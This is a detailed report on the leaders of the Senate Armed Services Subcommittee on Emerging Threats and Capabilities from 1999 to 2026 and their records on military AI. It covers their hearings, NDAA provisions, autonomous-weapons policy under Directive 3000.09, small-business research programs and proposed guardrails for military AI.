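# The Leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities and Their Records on Military AI

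## The subcommittee and the senators who have led it

The Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities is one of seven subcommittees of the US Senate Armed Services Committee. The full committee writes the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. The subcommittee oversees much of the military's scientific research, along with special operations, intelligence, counterterrorism and defenses against weapons of mass destruction. As of December 2026, its chair, who comes from the majority party and presides at hearings, is Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, and its ranking member, who leads the minority party's members, is Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat.

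The subcommittee matters to military AI mainly because it oversees the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The government founded DARPA in 1958 to pay for research too risky or too long-term for the armed services' own programs. Its program managers fund teams at universities and companies, usually for a few years at a time, and this funding supported much of the early American work on AI and self-driving vehicles. The subcommittee held a hearing on AI in 2019 and returned to it in May 2026.

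### What it oversees, and what it does not

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittees* page for 2023–2024 gives the fullest description. The subcommittee covers science and technology, special operations, intelligence, counterterrorism, security cooperation with foreign forces, information operations, countering weapons of mass destruction, and homeland defense. It oversees the under secretary of defense for research and engineering and agencies including DARPA, Special Operations Command and the National Security Agency. The page also lists the Army and Air Force budget accounts under this subcommittee, in the same words as the Airland subcommittee's entry. That looks like a copying error, because those accounts exclude the "technology base", the early-stage research that this subcommittee has handled since 1999.

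Artificial intelligence appears in none of the seven descriptions, and in practice several subcommittees share the subject. Cybersecurity covers cyber forces, Cyber Command and the Department of Defense's chief information officers. Readiness and Management Support covers contracting and acquisition policy, so a dispute over the terms on which the military buys an AI model falls at least partly to it. Airland and Seapower handle the purchase of aircraft, vehicles and ships, including uncrewed ones, and Airland held the March 2016 hearing on Army and Air Force drones. Strategic Forces covers nuclear weapons and missile defense. It also covers the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, although countering weapons of mass destruction is nominally an Emerging Threats subject. The full committee handles nominations itself and normally hears testimony from the secretary of defense.

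The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is also missing from the published lists. The Department of Defense set it up in 2015 to buy commercial technology for the military, often from companies with little experience of defense contracts. Its work includes both research and acquisition.

Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, is the Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review some kinds of autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It does not ban autonomous weapons. Because it is not a statute, the Department can rewrite it without asking Congress. A senator who wants a rule that outlasts the current secretary has to put it into law, usually through the NDAA.

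### What its leaders can do

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Report on the Activities of the Committee on Armed Services* (2018) reprints the committee's rules for 2015–2016, which let each subcommittee hold hearings, take evidence and report to the full committee on matters referred to it. The subcommittee's chair must consult the ranking member before setting hearing dates or naming witnesses, but does not need the ranking member's consent. A ranking member who wants a hearing on autonomous weapons can ask for one, and can raise the subject with any witness who appears, but cannot schedule the hearing alone.

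The chair cannot issue a subpoena alone. A majority of the full committee must approve it, so a chair who wants a reluctant company executive to testify must persuade colleagues who may never have attended a subcommittee hearing. As a result, most of a leader's public work is asking questions. Witnesses file written statements at least 48 hours ahead, which gives staff some time to prepare. With a good question, a leader can get an official's commitment on the record but cannot force the official to keep it.

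Leaders also use the position to speak for their states. When Mark Kelly of Arizona became chair in 2021, his office's announcement, *Senator Kelly Named Chair of Armed Services Subcommittee on Emerging Threats*, highlighted the intelligence missions at Fort Huachuca, an Army post in his state.

The leaders also have power over the text of the NDAA. The American Institute of Physics guide *Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities* (1999) explains that in Congress, an authorization gives a department permission to spend and sets policy, while a separate appropriation provides the money. The guide describes the subcommittee as the Senate's authorizing panel for much of the Department's research and development.

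The NDAA for fiscal 2000, the first that the subcommittee worked on, shows the route a provision takes. The dates come from the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Report on the Activities of the Committee on Armed Services* (2001) and, for the markups, from the committee's calendar:

1. The president's budget request reached the committee on February 1, 1999. The committee and its subcommittees then held 49 hearings with 243 witnesses.
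2. The subcommittees scheduled their markups for May 10 and 11. A markup is the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it, and each subcommittee marks up its own part of the NDAA.
3. The full committee's markup followed on May 12 and 13, and the bill went to the Senate on May 17.
4. Senators offered 148 amendments on the floor over 37 hours of debate, and passed the bill on May 27 by 92 votes to 3.
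5. Negotiators from the two chambers began to reconcile the Senate and House bills on July 13 and filed a joint text on August 6. Both chambers approved it in September, and the president signed it on October 5.

In recent years, informal talks between the two armed services committees have often replaced the formal negotiation in step 5, but the order is otherwise much the same.

A provision on AI can enter at almost any of these points. It may already be in the base text, the draft the committee starts from, which staff help write and which usually carries no senator's name. It may also come from the House, or from an amendment in the subcommittee, in the full committee or on the floor. Much of the bargaining happens at the stage that leaves the fewest written records. In 2016 the subcommittee marked up its portion in open session on May 10, but the full committee then worked on the whole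 bill in closed session for two days and printed no record of the meetings. The committee announces its roll-call votes, but these do not show who thought of a provision or who agreed to drop one.

Senators also sit on several subcommittees at once. In 2023–2024, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Reed, Wicker Announce SASC Subcommittee Assignments for 118th Congress*, Ernst was this subcommittee's ranking member and also sat on Airland and Cybersecurity. Kirsten Gillibrand, the New York Democrat who was then its chair, also sat on Cybersecurity and Strategic Forces. When either of them proposed something on AI, leading this subcommittee was only one of several possible reasons. The same difficulty applies to the fiscal 2027 NDAA's provisions on human control of AI. A leader's questions, bills and amendments are good evidence of what that senator cared about, but much weaker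 evidence that the law would have been different under someone else.

### The leaders since 1999

John Warner, the Virginia Republican who then chaired the full committee, created the subcommittee in January 1999. Eighteen senators have served as its chair or ranking member, and ten of them have chaired it.

| Congress | Chair | Ranking member |
|---|---|---|
| 106th (1999–2000) | Pat Roberts (R-Kansas) | Jeff Bingaman (D-New Mexico) |
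| 107th (2001–2002), to July 12, 2001 | Pat Roberts | Mary Landrieu (D-Louisiana) |
| 107th, from July 13, 2001 | Mary Landrieu | Pat Roberts |
| 108th (2003–2004) | Pat Roberts | Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) |
| 109th (2005–2006) | John Cornyn (R-Texas) | Jack Reed |
| 110th (2007–2008) | Jack Reed | Elizabeth Dole (R-North Carolina) |
| 111th (2009–2010), to October 2009 | Jack Reed | Roger Wicker (R-Mississippi) |
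| 111th, from October 2009 | Bill Nelson (D-Florida) | George LeMieux (R-Florida) |
| 112th (2011–2012) | Kay Hagan (D-North Carolina) | Rob Portman (R-Ohio) |
| 113th (2013–2014) | Kay Hagan | Deb Fischer (R-Nebraska) |
| 114th (2015–2016) | Deb Fischer | Bill Nelson |
| 115th (2017–2018) | Joni Ernst (R-Iowa) | Martin Heinrich (D-New Mexico) |
| 116th (2019–2020) | Joni Ernst | Gary Peters (D-Michigan) |
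| 117th (2021–2022) | Mark Kelly (D-Arizona) | Joni Ernst |
| 118th (2023–2024) | Kirsten Gillibrand (D-New York) | Joni Ernst |
| 119th (2025–2026) | Joni Ernst | Elissa Slotkin (D-Michigan) |

Two of the changes came mid-Congress, so lists that give one pair of leaders per Congress omit them. In June 2001, James Jeffords of Vermont left the Republican Party, which gave Democrats the Senate majority. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Report on the Activities of the Committee on Armed Services* (2003) records that Landrieu and Roberts swapped places in July.

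The 2009 change had a smaller cause: the committee reshuffled its subcommittees after two new senators joined. Dupont (2009) dates the new line-up to October 22. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Nelson came over from Strategic Forces, LeMieux arrived as a new member, and Reed and Wicker went to lead Seapower. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Committee on Armed Services Announces Revised Subcommittee Assignments for 111th Congress* (2010), from that December, still lists Nelson and LeMieux in their posts.

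Secondary lists also give the wrong chair for entire Congresses. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, names Kelly as chair for 2023–2024, but the committee's announcement lists Gillibrand as chair and Kelly as chair of the Airland subcommittee.

Reed and Wicker, who led the subcommittee together for eight months in 2009, are now the ranking member and chair of the full committee. Ernst has held one of the subcommittee's two top seats in every Congress since 2017. With no recent period without her for comparison, the effect of a change of leader is harder to measure.

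### The agenda before 2017

Warner wanted the subcommittee to give the Department's work on new threats a single focus, and by new threats he meant terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, information warfare and drug trafficking. The Senate Armed Services Committee's calendar for 1999 follows that list closely. Under Roberts, the subcommittee took testimony in March on information warfare, terrorism and proliferation, and in April on the science and technology program and the drug trade. In October it turned to joint experiments by the military services and the danger of biological attacks on American agriculture. The subcommittee met 15 times in its first two years, as often as the Readiness subcommittee and more often than any of the other four.

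Research remained one of the subcommittee's several subjects. In spring 2003, when Roberts was chairman again, the committee's calendar listed one subcommittee hearing on the science and technology program and another on Special Operations Command. By 2015–2016, under Fischer and Nelson, the focus had shifted toward terrorism and cyber operations. The subcommittee held nine hearings and briefings in those two years, not counting its two markups. Three dealt with terrorism, two with Iran, two with cyber operations and one with aid to foreign militaries.

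The ninth hearing was about technology, and it is the closest thing in these lists to an early hearing on autonomy. On April 12, 2016, the subcommittee examined the Department's "technology offsets initiative", a plan to use new technology to make up for rivals' gains in conventional forces. Autonomous systems and human-machine teams were central to the plan. The committee's record gives only the witnesses' surnames, but they match Arati Prabhakar, then director of DARPA; Stephen Welby, the Department's research chief; and William Roper, who ran an office that found new uses for existing weapons. This single hearing, part of a review of the coming year's budget, took place under Fischer, before Ernst took over.

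The subcommittee's remit changed soon afterward. An earlier version of the committee's *Subcommittees* page, from 2015–2016, listed cyber security first among its responsibilities and the technology base as a "special additional area". In 2017 the committee created a separate cybersecurity subcommittee, which Defense Daily's *SASC Announces Subcommittee Chairs* reported alongside the appointments of Ernst and Heinrich. By 2023 science and technology headed the list. The order of a list proves little, but losing cyber must have left the subcommittee some time for other subjects, whoever chaired it. *Ernst to Chair Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities*, her first statement in the post, released by her office, began its account of the threats with ISIS and other radical groups before turning to hostile states, much as the old agenda had.

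### The change due in January 2027

Ernst and Peters did not run for reelection in November 2026, and both leave the Senate in January 2027. The other recent leaders (Heinrich, Kelly, Gillibrand and Slotkin) have terms ending in 2029 or 2031.

Ernst's departure means Republicans need a new leader on the subcommittee for the first time since 2017, whichever party wins the Senate. The chair goes to the majority party. If Republicans keep the majority, their new leader would succeed Ernst as chair, and Slotkin could stay on as ranking member. If Democrats win it, the new Republican leader would be ranking member, and Slotkin would be the obvious candidate for chair. The sitting ranking member became chair in five of the six changes of Senate majority since 1999. The exception was 2021, when Kelly became chair although Peters was ranking member.

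The committee usually names its subcommittee leaders after the new Congress has met. It announced them on January 30, 2003; February 18, 2005; March 9, 2011; and January 24, 2025. If it follows that pattern, it would name Ernst's successor no earlier than late January 2027.

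## From Ernst's first chairmanship to Kelly and Gillibrand, 2017 to 2024

Ernst became chair in 2017, with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, as ranking member. In their second year, Congress passed its first detailed law on military AI, part of the NDAA for fiscal 2019, which President Trump signed on August 13, 2018. Section 238 organized the Department of Defense's work on AI. A separate section created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary panel of outside experts.

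### The fiscal 2019 provisions and who wrote them

Section 238 gave the secretary of defense a year to name a senior official to coordinate the Department's AI work, as Inside Global Tech's *AI Update NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI* (2018) explained. That official had to write a strategic plan, move AI from research into use, bring in companies and universities, and develop ethical and legal policies for AI in operations. The section put no limit on autonomous weapons. The bill also ordered classified reports comparing American and rival capabilities in AI, hypersonics, quantum science and directed energy, according to C4ISRNET's *How Congress wants DoD to tackle AI and machine learning in 2019* (2018).

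Section 238 contains a five-part definition of AI, which Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces. The definition is very broad, ranging from any set of techniques that approximates a cognitive task to robots that plan and act. Congress also told the secretary to set an official definition by August 13, 2019. Aftergood (2019) reported in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security, and More from CRS* that the Department missed that deadline. Section 238 has remained in law, and in 2026 Harrigan, a House Republican from North Carolina, proposed to rewrite it rather than replace it in his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

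The framework probably came from the Senate, but it is unclear which senator wrote it. The bill that the U.S. Senate passed in June 2018 already had a section with the same title, numbered 226. The House started from a different idea, an AI policy and oversight council, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5515—FY19 National Defense* (2018).

Ernst has the best claim to credit among the subcommittee's leaders, though only a partial one. Her office's *Ernst Completes FY19 NDAA Conference* lists, among the provisions she secured, one to better coordinate the Defense Department's AI research with universities and industry. That fits part of section 238, though her office gave no section number. In a floor speech printed as *National Defense Authorization Bill* (2018), she also told the Senate that she and Heinrich had worked to add money for AI, unmanned systems, hypersonics and directed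 energy.

In his office's *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich Highlights FY19 National Defense Authorization Act* (2018), Heinrich also claimed credit, as ranking member, for adding $566.2 million to the president's request for science and technology. The document's nine-page list of provisions is mostly about New Mexico's laboratories, bases and test ranges, and includes none specifically on AI. The closest is an amendment to give the Department quicker access to university experts in several fields, including autonomy. The list also mentions a subcommittee hearing, held at his request, on moving technology out of the laboratory.

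Neither of them created the Commission. The American Institute of Physics named Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired the House subcommittee of the same name, as the key lawmaker behind it. The leaders of the Senate subcommittee also couldn't appoint any of its members, because the chairs and ranking members of six full committees chose twelve of the fifteen.

### The hearing of March 12, 2019

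Seven months after the law passed, the subcommittee held a public hearing on the Department's AI work. Ernst was still chair, and Gary Peters of Michigan had just replaced Heinrich as ranking member. The hearing lasted 76 minutes, and four senators attended, according to the official transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019). Ernst and Peters took turns presiding because the Senate was voting.

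The three witnesses were Peter Highnam, deputy director of DARPA; Michael Brown, who ran DIU; and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Department had ordered the center's creation in June 2018, before section 238 became law, to spread AI across the armed services. Shanahan had been in the job for about two months and had previously run Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video.

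Ernst began by saying that Russia and China were investing heavily in military AI and that the Department had to adopt it quickly or lose its technological edge. She wanted to know how to speed up adoption, how to coordinate hundreds of separate projects, and where to invest in research. Peters also wanted AI in fielded systems quickly, but he spent more time on long-term research, work with universities and companies, and the government's need for experts. Neither senator mentioned ethics or rules for autonomous weapons in these opening remarks.

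Highnam said the most about what AI could not do. He showed the senators a photograph of a panda that a system had recognized correctly. After someone added visual noise too faint for a person to notice, the system identified the animal as a gibbon with high certainty. In another example, a small sticker on a stop sign made a system mistake it for a speed limit sign. He said an enemy could use the same trick as a new kind of camouflage. DARPA was putting $2 billion into AI research, partly to build systems that could explain their conclusions.

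Ernst asked how DARPA, the center and the armed services kept track of one another's research. Highnam and Brown said that DARPA did the long-term research, DIU tested commercial products within about two years, and the center would spread what worked. But Shanahan said that by one count the Department had 511 projects in fiscal 2018 with AI as their main focus, and that he could not yet tell whether they served a common end. He wanted a full list of projects and budgets before judging that.

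Heinrich, still a member of the subcommittee, asked whether the services were coordinating with the center on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year, as the Department had told them to. Shanahan replied that the arrangement was not fully in place. He thought section 238 gave him enough authority, and suggested allowing a year for the center to deliver something useful and two years to judge whether it was changing the Department.

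The printed record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), also includes the senators' written questions. Heinrich asked where the $927 million requested for AI in fiscal 2020 would go. Shanahan answered that $409 million would go to DARPA, $268 million to the center and $250 million to Project Maven. The Department's total spending on AI was classified, however, and Heinrich complained that the budget had no separate line for AI, which left the money scattered under general headings.

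Peters asked what stopped the military from using commercial AI, suggesting slow procurement, late budgets and extra security reviews as possible causes. Brown said DIU described a problem in a sentence or a paragraph, rather than issuing a long list of requirements, and let companies propose solutions. It aimed to sign a contract within 60 days. Peters also asked Shanahan whether he needed new legal powers. Shanahan said no, but added that his answer might be different in a year.

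Ernst followed up in writing, asking all three witnesses about obstacles to buying AI. Highnam reported none at DARPA. Brown said that DIU had depended on an Army contracting office that could not keep up with demand, and that it had received its own authority to sign prototype agreements only in November 2018. Shanahan thought the acquisition system was still better suited to buying weapons hardware than software that developers keep revising.

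Her last round of questions at the hearing was about office work, which she called the "more mundane, everyday uses of AI". She asked whether AI could help the Department pass a financial audit, something it had never done. Shanahan said yes, if the Department could work out the scope of the job. Highnam was much more doubtful in his later written answer. He wrote that AI could help auditors look for fraudulent transactions, but that the knowledge an auditor needed was "well beyond current AI capabilities".

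**Workforce.** The center had 30 people and expected to have more than 50 within five months. Shanahan could ask the services for their best AI staff, but said there were too few to go around. When Peters asked in writing what would help, Shanahan requested relief from the federal pay cap, which was then $166,500, and permission to pay incentives to staff who moved within the Department. Heinrich asked whether the military should treat computer science as a core competency, with its own career tracks. Shanahan called himself the "strongest possible proponent" of having the services consider it.

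**Ethics and autonomous weapons.** Peters was the first senator to raise ethics, more than halfway through the hearing. He asked the witnesses to name their biggest concerns about military AI and explain what they were doing about them. Shanahan said the algorithms in Project Maven were "light years away" from fully autonomous weapons. He added that Department policy already governed autonomy in weapons and that the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory panel, was spending a year drafting principles for AI. He worried more about algorithms that failed in unexpected ways, and promised rigorous testing before the Department fielded anything.

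Peters replied that adversaries might not hold themselves to similar rules, which could put American troops at risk. He then asked whether the Department was consulting philosophers and ethicists as well as engineers. Highnam mentioned an ethics panel at a DARPA conference the week before, then raised two technical problems: bias in training data, and vehicles that adapt to surprises in ways their designers do not fully understand. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program was working on the second, trying to guarantee that such vehicles stay within safe limits.

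At the hearing, no senator followed up by asking what human judgment over a weapon should involve, or whether Congress should turn the Department's policy into law. Ernst called lethal autonomous weapons something "that we need to fully vet and explore even more", then moved on to the audit. Heinrich asked about ethics only in a written question, and received a general reply that the Department was fully committed to ethical use and that responsibility for it was widely shared.

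Peters also asked in writing why Google had left Project Maven and how the military could keep working with Silicon Valley. Google had decided in 2018 not to continue its work on the project after employees protested. Shanahan answered that Google had been one of many subcontractors, had finished its work, and had the right to choose its contracts. He acknowledged that most AI companies did not depend on the military for business and that their employees might have ethical objections. Brown had told the hearing that the usual obstacle was money rather than ethics, because the Department was a poor customer for young companies. Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, was the only senator to bring up the SBIR program, which funds research by small businesses and later became a large part of Ernst's work.

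Ernst and Peters differed slightly. Both wanted faster adoption of AI, but Ernst put more weight on efficiency and Peters more on people, research and ethics. Only Peters spent hearing time asking about limits.

### Heinrich's and Peters's bills

Heinrich, who was no longer the ranking member in 2019, wrote more of that year's subcommittee-related AI legislation than either of the subcommittee's leaders is known to have written. He introduced the Armed Forces Digital Advantage Act on May 15, two months after the hearing. It would create military career tracks for computer scientists and put one official in charge of recruiting them, both ideas he had raised in written questions to Shanahan. He may have drafted the bill before asking those questions, so the hearing did not necessarily lead to it.

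The full committee added the bill to its version of the fiscal 2020 NDAA, as the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich Highlights FY20 National Defense Authorization Act* records. The final law kept a version of it in section 230, which makes digital skills a core competency of the Department's workforce. The committee also adopted three smaller AI amendments of his:

- $7.5 million to speed up the use of commercial AI, with DIU and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center working together;
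- a briefing for Congress, due by September 1, 2019, on every AI investment and its place in the budget;
- more time for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had lost some to a government shutdown.

The briefing directly addressed the lack of a budget line for AI, which Heinrich had raised in his written questions. The Commission's extension was less specific to him, since the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2500—FY20 National Defense* (2019) also proposed one.

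Heinrich's most ambitious bill, the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, covered much more than the military. It would have set up a national AI strategy and spent $2.2 billion on it over five years. He filed it as an amendment to the fiscal 2020 NDAA with Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, according to his office's *Heinrich Files Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as Amendment to Defense Bill*. It did not become law in that form. A year later, the fiscal 2021 NDAA included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which had a similar purpose but was based mainly on a House science committee bill.

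Heinrich also worked on AI outside the Armed Services Committee. He sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and according to the Grant County Beat's *Bill includes measures to protect the integrity of the election process*, that committee's yearly bill included his requirement for regular briefings on the AI projects of the military and the intelligence agencies. He left Armed Services in 2021. His best-known later bill, the CREATE AI Act of 2023, would have given researchers access to shared computing power and data, but it did not pass before that Congress ended.

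Peters's main AI bills came through other committees too. In 2017, while he was an ordinary member of the subcommittee, he and John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the AV START Act to set federal rules for self-driving cars. The Commerce Committee approved it, but the full Senate never voted on it.

From 2021 to early 2025 Peters chaired the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which oversees how federal agencies are run. The post gave him much more control over legislation than he had as the subcommittee's ranking member, and two of his bills with Portman became law in 2022. The AI Training Act set up AI training for federal employees who buy technology. The Advancing American AI Act, aimed mainly at civilian agencies, set rules for how they adopt AI and report their uses of it. Congress passed this act as part of the fiscal 2023 NDAA, although it was not the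 work of the Armed Services Committee.

A third bill, the PREPARED for AI Act of 2024, would have made agencies assess the risks of AI systems before buying or using them. Peters wrote it with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. His committee approved it in July 2024, but that Congress ended without enacting it. Peters was still working on the questions about risk he had raised in 2019, now from a post where he could do more about them.

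### Kelly and Gillibrand in the chair

Under Mark Kelly, in 2021 and 2022, the subcommittee treated AI as one part of a wider effort to get new technology to the troops. Its hearing on April 6, 2022, was titled "Accelerating Innovation for the Warfighter". The witnesses were Heidi Shyu, the Department's research chief; Stefanie Tompkins, the director of DARPA; and Brown, in his last year at DIU. Shyu had named 14 priority technologies that February, including "trusted AI and autonomy". Two of the same agencies had also answered for how fast they could deliver at the 2019 hearing, which had a narrower subject.

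Kirsten Gillibrand used the chair differently. Her best-known hearings as chair, on April 19, 2023, and November 19, 2024, were about unidentified anomalous phenomena, the government's term for UFOs. They examined the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office, which investigates objects that military personnel and sensors cannot identify. In 2021, before she became chair, Gillibrand led the push for an NDAA provision requiring the Department to set up such an office. Sean Kirkpatrick, then the office's director, told the subcommittee in 2023 that the office was tracking more than 650 cases and had found no credible evidence of extraterrestrial activity. His successor, Jon Kosloski, testified in 2024.

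Gillibrand's two hearings on this subject in two years are the clearest case of a chair's own interests shaping the subcommittee's public work. Few subjects were less likely to reach the agenda without the chair's interest, whereas nearly any chair might have called DARPA and DIU to talk about innovation.

The Armed Services Committee remained interested in AI under Gillibrand. On the day of her 2023 hearing, the Cybersecurity subcommittee, where she and Ernst also had seats, held a hearing on how AI could improve military operations. The fiscal 2024 NDAA contained a provision on a governing council for the Department's chief digital and AI officer. Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* noted that both chambers had included it in their bills. The provision is under the law's cyberspace heading, and nothing in its published history connects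 it to Gillibrand.

The Defense Department revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, around the time Gillibrand succeeded Kelly as chair. Ernst was ranking member under both. Kelly and Gillibrand each proposed bills on human control of military AI in 2026, but neither is known for a comparable bill from their time as chair.

### Public hearing topics, 2017 to 2026

| Congress | Chair | Examples of public hearing topics |
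|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–2018) | Ernst | Special operations; weapons of mass destruction; moving technology out of the laboratory |
| 116th (2019–2020) | Ernst | The Department's AI initiatives |
| 117th (2021–2022) | Kelly | Faster innovation, with DARPA and DIU |
| 118th (2023–2024) | Gillibrand | Unidentified anomalous phenomena, twice |
| 119th (2025–2026) | Ernst | Military research, including AI and autonomy |

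The table gives only some examples, so it cannot be used to judge how much time any chair spent on AI. The subcommittee kept working on its older subjects as technology gained ground. In April 2018, it held the hearing printed as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *United States Special Operations Command's Efforts to Transform the Force* (2018). The same year, it took testimony on the military's role in countering weapons of mass destruction, which appears in the committee's *Defending the Homeland*.

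The public record also has gaps. Printed hearing volumes appear late; the one for March 2019 came out in 2021. Work on the NDAA is often closed to the public. The Senate Armed Services Committee's archived schedule (2018) lists the full committee's markup of the fiscal 2019 bill as closed and the subcommittees' markups as a mix of open and closed sessions. Senators settled the Senate's version of what became section 238 in those meetings.

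## Ernst and Slotkin on autonomous weapons and AI companies, 2025 and 2026

Ernst returned to the chair in January 2025, and Elissa Slotkin became ranking member in her first month as a senator. Their fullest public discussion of military AI came on May 19, 2026, at a hearing on the Department of Defense's research budget for fiscal 2027. The main witness was Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who appeared with research officials from the Army, Navy and Air Force. The official transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), lists seven senators as present, of whom Ernst was the only Republican. Six asked questions, and five of them (Ernst, Slotkin, Peters, Kelly and Reed) had led the subcommittee at some point.

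Michael had more control over military technology than any of the witnesses at the 2019 hearing on AI. DARPA, DIU and the Department's Chief Digital and AI Office now all reported to him. He had cut the Department's list of priority technologies from 14 to six, one of which was "applied artificial intelligence". He told the senators that 1.4 million of the Department's 3 million people had used its generative AI tools since it opened a department-wide platform, GenAI.mil, compared with 80,000 before.

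In her opening statement, Ernst called for new technology to reach the military faster. She said that in Ukraine the time from invention to battlefield use had shrunk from months to minutes, and she thought American small businesses could do the same for the US military. She also wanted to discuss autonomous systems and to know whether the Department was using frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, "to the greatest extent possible".

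### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

In her second round of questions, Ernst discussed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the Department's body for fielding uncrewed and autonomous systems. She said its budget would go from $225 million to about $55 billion in fiscal 2027. The new budget would be roughly 240 times the old one and nearly seven times what the Army, Navy and Air Force together requested for science and technology, although the second comparison is rough because DAWG fields systems as well as developing them.

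Ernst said the Department was also combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, "was not designed to contemplate". She asked Michael if the Department had formally reviewed whether its rules were keeping up with DAWG's growth.

Michael did not say whether there had been a review. He said the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that the Department's policy office would lead the work. One reason was the recent fighting with Iran, which had made the Department want autonomous systems that could find and destroy mines. Another was Golden Dome, the planned national missile defense system. Its space-based interceptors would have about 90 seconds after launch to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile, before the missile released decoys and multiple munitions. Michael expected the policy to change more often than in the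 past and to account for different levels of risk.

Ernst said she absolutely agreed, but she and Michael had described different problems. She was worried that weapons programs were outgrowing the rules for overseeing them, which is a reason for more review. Most of Michael's examples were weapons the Department wanted to have, which suggests a directive that permits more. A revised directive could do both, but Ernst didn't ask what it would contain or when it would be ready.

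Still, Ernst's position had developed since the 2019 hearing, where she mentioned autonomous weapons only briefly. This time she named the program, its funding and the policy that might not fit them. She credited Slotkin with the point that policy had to develop along with the programs. Ernst did not want anyone to mistake oversight for opposition, and she noted that China and Russia had fewer concerns about governing these systems.

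Reed had asked each service where its research money was going up or down. The Army planned to rely more on commercial investment in autonomy, and the Air Force had accepted some "near-term risk" in autonomous AI for its collaborative platforms. Both services were therefore spending less of their own research money on autonomy in the same year that DAWG's request grew so much, a difference no senator pursued.

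### Ernst's small-business legislation

Ernst's main legislative achievement on military technology in these two years came through the Senate Small Business Committee, which she chairs. The committee handles the SBIR research program and a related one, STTR. A company usually gets a small Phase I award to test an idea, then a larger Phase II award to develop it. In Phase III, the company moves to a commercial product or a military contract, and the money must come from outside the programs. Many companies fail between the prototype and the contract, a gap that defense officials call the "valley of death". STTR is similar but requires the company to work with a university or other research institution.

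Congress let both programs lapse on September 30, 2025, while senators argued over how to change them, and the programs did not resume until April 2026. Ernst's 2025 bill, the INNOVATE Act, proposed Strategic Breakthrough Awards of up to $30 million, much larger than ordinary SBIR awards, for companies that could raise matching funds. It also proposed a lifetime limit on how much one company could collect from the programs, because Ernst wanted to target companies that win repeated awards without producing much that the military uses.

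Critics of the bill objected that a lifetime limit would also shut out firms with long records of useful research. They thought the matching requirement would favor companies that already had venture capital. Edward Markey of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed making the programs permanent.

The reauthorization created the Strategic Breakthrough Awards. Ernst told the hearing that they would let the Department expand the best technologies quickly, "with buy-in from our acquisition officials". Those officials control the contracts that small companies need after their research money runs out. The reauthorization also requires agencies to cap the number of proposals a company can submit. When Jeanne Shaheen asked how the Department would apply the cap, Michael said it would apply to each research topic separately, which would reduce abuse while giving every company a chance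 to take part.

Ernst connected the law to autonomous weapons. She said DAWG depended heavily on newer commercial companies for its software and hardware, and that these were often the companies that needed help to survive until they won a production contract. She asked Michael how Congress could measure whether the reauthorization was helping more of them do so.

He gave her an example but no overall measure of results. He said he could follow a company from its first SBIR award to a regular place in the budget because he now oversaw most of the Department's innovation offices. His example was Castelion, which had made that transition and was developing hypersonic missiles for less than $500,000 each, compared with $50 million for current ones. Janet Wolfson of the Air Force named two makers of autonomous systems, Anduril and Shield AI, which had used a similar Air Force scheme and were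 now worth about $61 billion and $12 billion. These examples show that the approach can work, but not how often, since nobody counted the companies that failed. Dave Tremper of the Navy came closest to a measure, estimating that the Navy's Phase III investment was returning about two to one on Phase I.

### Slotkin on China and who should set the limits

Slotkin wanted to win the AI race with China as much as Ernst did, and she had no patience with people who saw "a dark cloud over this race". She said that China was 6 to 12 months behind and that the outcome would depend on "people, chips, and power", by which she meant electricity. The subcommittee had recently received a classified briefing on the race, and she thought the public should hear more about it.

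She asked Michael to explain in plain English what would happen if China won. He described distillation as copying an American model for a fraction of its cost, and said Chinese developers could then remove the safeguards and use the copy for cyberattacks or for biological or chemical weapons. He also said that the Chinese Communist Party could order its AI companies to build whatever it wanted, and that AI could make Chinese spying on American phone networks faster and more intrusive.

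Slotkin then asked how the United States could keep its values and still win against a rival with no such limits. Her own answer was the AI Guardrails Act, which she had already introduced. She wanted a human involved in life-and-death decisions, a human decision before any nuclear launch, and no domestic surveillance. Michael replied that the country had to stay ahead on chips, power, innovation and investment, and stop the theft of its models, but he did not say which limits he would accept.

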